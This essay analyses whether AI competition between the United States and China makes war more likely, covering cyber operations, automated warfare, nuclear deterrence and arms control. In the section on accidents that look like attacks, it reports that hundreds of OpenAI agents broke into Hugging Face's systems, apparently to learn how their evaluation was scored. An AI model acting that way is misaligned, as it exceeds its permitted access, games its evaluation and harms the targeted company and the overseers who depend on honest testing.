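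Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. He wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to make their own harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. Resilience is useful whether progress is sudden or gradual, but Mazarr's forecast of gradual progress is less certain because OpenAI is now trying to automate much of its own research. If that works, the steps could come much closer together.

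### Offence, defence and cyber operations

Two equally strong states can also fight because each fears that the other will attack first. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, war would destroy 20% of it, and whoever strikes first has a 70% chance of winning what is left. Striking first is then worth 56 to each state, and 100 cannot be divided into two shares of 56. If war destroyed 30%, striking first would be worth 49, and an equal split would satisfy both. Powell treats this as another commitment problem, since both states would be better off if they could credibly promise not to strike.

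AI would therefore raise the risk of war if it favoured attackers. On land, it may instead lower the risk. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, guesses that AI will help defenders, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, and better surveillance and targeting make this deadlier. But he recognises exceptions, since Azerbaijan used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

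Cyber operations are a better test of the offence-defence balance, because AI is already very good at them, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. But the owners of these systems can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Fearon thinks the net effect would be unclear if both sides had equally capable AI.

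How long a system is exposed to attack depends partly on how quickly its owner repairs it. Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to find a flaw, and the defender gets an equally good model four months later. A software company that needs a month to install the fix is exposed for five months, four of them because of the gap between the models. A power station that needs a year is exposed for sixteen months, and would still be exposed for twelve if there were no gap. For old infrastructure, slow maintenance may matter more than which country has the better AI.

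Success in cyberspace doesn't guarantee success in war, however. In February 2022, about an hour before it invaded Ukraine, Russia disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The attack disrupted communications, but Russia failed to take Kyiv. Fearon expects such effects to be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow up quickly with conventional force.

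Cyberweapons are most useful at the start of a war, and the flaw that one exploits loses its value once the system's owner finds it. A government that expected war within weeks would therefore have some reason to use its best attacks early. Fearon also identifies a restraining effect, which is that commanders who suspect an enemy is inside their systems can't be confident that a complicated operation will work, so starting one is riskier.

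### Faster fighting and less testing

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre worries most that AI could make war too fast for people to control. One army automates to gain speed, its rival automates to keep up, and neither gains an advantage. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster than people, "even if they’re bad". Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decisions.

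Scharre compares this to automated trading. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can halt two armies in a crisis, so their governments would have to agree on a substitute.

This mechanism can work only if armed forces give machines authority over lethal force beyond narrow tasks such as shooting down incoming missiles. There are early signs of this. Arbel and Tokson report that both Russia and Ukraine use some drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. But most drones in the war still have human pilots, and neither country's drones can decide to widen it.

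Competition could also put unreliable systems into service. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. The programme was under pressure to keep to its schedule because of a funding deadline, not an arms race, and it carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic problem. In April 2000, that problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. Hegseth's instruction to give the armed forces new models within 30 days of their release creates similar pressure for AI.

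Armed forces also have strong reasons to want equipment that works, as Scharre acknowledges. But they accept more danger than most employers. Accidents killed more than 5,000 American service members from 2006 to 2020, nearly 32% of those who died.

A more basic objection is that faster fighting matters only once fighting has begun. Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that governments don't start wars by accident, because someone has to decide that war is worthwhile. Similarly, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war soon. On this view, automation is more likely to turn a small clash into a large one than to cause the first shot. Such escalation would still be serious for two countries whose ships and aircraft often operate close together.

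### Accidents that look like attacks

A government can deliberately choose war in response to something that nobody intended. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how AI could cause this. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored. Hugging Face could not have known this from the intrusion itself, and hundreds of coordinated agents breaking into a company's systems could easily look like the work of a government.

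Hugging Face is an American company, and nobody thought the attack was an act of war. If the agents had instead entered a Chinese military contractor's network during a crisis over Taiwan, OpenAI's explanation would have been true but hard to believe. Chinese officials would have had to accept that a leading American AI company had happened to lose control of its agents at that moment.

Governments have made this kind of mistake before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into Pentagon computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. The hackers were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington blamed a targeting error, but Beijing did not accept that explanation.

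Neither incident led to war between the governments involved, which is the best reason not to exaggerate this mechanism. In both cases officials had time to investigate or to wait for tempers to cool. The danger is greatest when an accident happens during a crisis and leaders believe they will lose the chance to respond if they wait. MAIM would increase this danger, because governments that expected secret sabotage would have reason to suspect it whenever a training run failed.

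### Races in quality and the spread of knowledge

Huntington argued in 1958 that arms races in quality are less likely to end in war than races in quantity. A race in numbers takes a growing share of each country's resources, and the side that can afford more may eventually win it. In a race for better weapons, each major invention partly erases the leader's advantage. Britain's launch of HMS Dreadnought in 1906 made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could start building the new type at a much smaller disadvantage. Huntington also thought war was most likely early in a race, before the two sides had adjusted to each other.

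AI competition looks more like a race in quality, and leads have been short. Because laboratories copy each other's methods within months, a country that falls behind has less reason to expect permanent subordination and so less reason to attack. In the table above, such a country would move from the rows with ten years at stake towards those with two.

Huntington's argument only partly fits AI. Better models have come largely from more chips and electricity, so the contest is also one of quantity, and it is becoming more expensive. He based the claim on a small number of historical races, and statistical studies of arms races and war do little to test it because they have mostly measured military spending and troop numbers. A race in quality can also produce a sudden breakthrough, which makes preventive war tempting.

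Fast copying also has a drawback, because a country that expects to lose its lead within months has only those months to use it. This may be another reason Burdette and Demelash thought an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than an attack to prevent one. Arbel and Tokson note that the best argument for a lasting lead is that AI could improve itself, with each advance speeding up the next. They expect diminishing returns and hardware limits to prevent this.

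### Nuclear deterrence

A few months' lead in AI would have to be worth a great deal to justify attacking a country with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that no likely form of AI would change this. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

An attacker planning a first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without a rehearsal under real conditions. The defender could add decoys cheaply, or move its launchers at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. It could also disconnect more of its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes, which would give a code-breaking computer no mathematical problem to solve.

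Missile defence faces similar difficulties. A state that could no longer rely on missiles could also deliver a bomb another way. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome often wins. This is why the United States has not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, despite having a far larger economy and arsenal. A country with better AI would have the same difficulty coercing China.

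This is a very good argument against the idea that AI could make a nuclear power safe to attack, but it is less good at predicting how leaders will behave. Brundage warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed, perhaps wrongly, that a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely. He is more concerned about mutual fear during a crisis, and about states building more weapons to restore their confidence. AI could therefore encourage a nuclear arms race even if it never made a first strike possible.

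### Talks and agreements

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was only a statement, and neither government can verify that the other is following it. It is still useful because keeping people in control of nuclear weapons is in each country's interest whatever the other does.

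Since then the two governments have made little visible progress. In June 2026 Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement to limit AI, although the governments had reportedly been considering official talks. In November, The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, in which they promise to share alerts about serious incidents. Such alerts could help prevent a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither the United States nor China signed.

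Ferguson compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s and recommends a rapid move to détente, an easing of tension based on arms control. The comparison is not entirely encouraging, because Washington and Moscow did not set up their hotline or sign their first nuclear test ban until 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened them both.

AI is also harder to inspect than missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, place it in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI are often identical, and to tell them apart, inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets that no government wants to reveal. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree on ways to distinguish military systems, such as separate hardware, and enforce the agreement together as a kind of cartel. Brundage proposes that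 inspectors account for computing power. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors who knew where the chips were could check whether the declared uses accounted for their total capacity.

These proposals address different dangers. A hotline or an incident alert can reduce the risk from accidents even between governments that don't trust each other. Preventive war is harder to address because, under Powell's theory, a promise not to exploit superintelligence later is not credible. A verified limit on building superintelligence would work better because it would prevent the shift in power that makes such a promise necessary.

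### The United States and China as rivals

Rider, Findley and Diehl found that arms races made war more likely in mature rivalries, so the history between two states matters. The table lists nine well-known episodes in which the United States or China threatened, displayed or used force against the other.

| Date | Episode |
|---|---|
| 1950–53 | Chinese and American troops fight in Korea |
| 1954–55 | China shells islands held by Taiwan, and the US threatens to intervene |
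| 1958 | China shells the islands again, and American warships escort supplies |
| 1965–68 | Chinese forces shoot down American aircraft during the Vietnam War |
| 1995–96 | China fires missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the US sends two aircraft carriers |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collide, and China detains the American crew |
| 2009 | Chinese ships obstruct an American surveillance ship, the Impeccable |
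| 2016 | The Chinese navy seizes an American underwater drone |
| 2023 | The US shoots down a Chinese balloon |

Researchers often call a rivalry enduring when it has produced at least six militarized disputes over 20 years or more. The United States and China easily meet that threshold if one counts from 1950. But relations improved greatly after President Nixon visited China in 1972, and one standard list of rivalries treats the period from 1996 as a new rivalry. The table has only five episodes since 1995, or six if one includes China's large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, though a full dataset would also include smaller incidents. The rivalry is therefore enduring or very close to it. An arms race would be most worrying between rivals of this kind, although the two countries' military budgets don't yet show one.

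Three of the nine episodes were about Taiwan, and none was about technology. Of the mechanisms above, only preventive war over AI would give the two countries a new reason to fight. The others would mostly make an existing dispute more dangerous, by helping one side strike first, speeding up the fighting or adding a misleading accident to a crisis. Taiwan is the obvious place for this to happen, because the dispute over it is territorial, the type Sample found most likely to escalate. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had played no part in starting it.

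AI also affects how much the United States and China would lose in a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A war would probably halt production, which gives both governments a reason to avoid one. But the United States depends more on those chips for AI, since its export controls already keep many of them from Chinese companies. Tighter controls slow Chinese AI development, but they also reduce what China would lose by fighting. This probably has only a small effect on Beijing's decision, because a war would also endanger China's foreign trade and could become nuclear.
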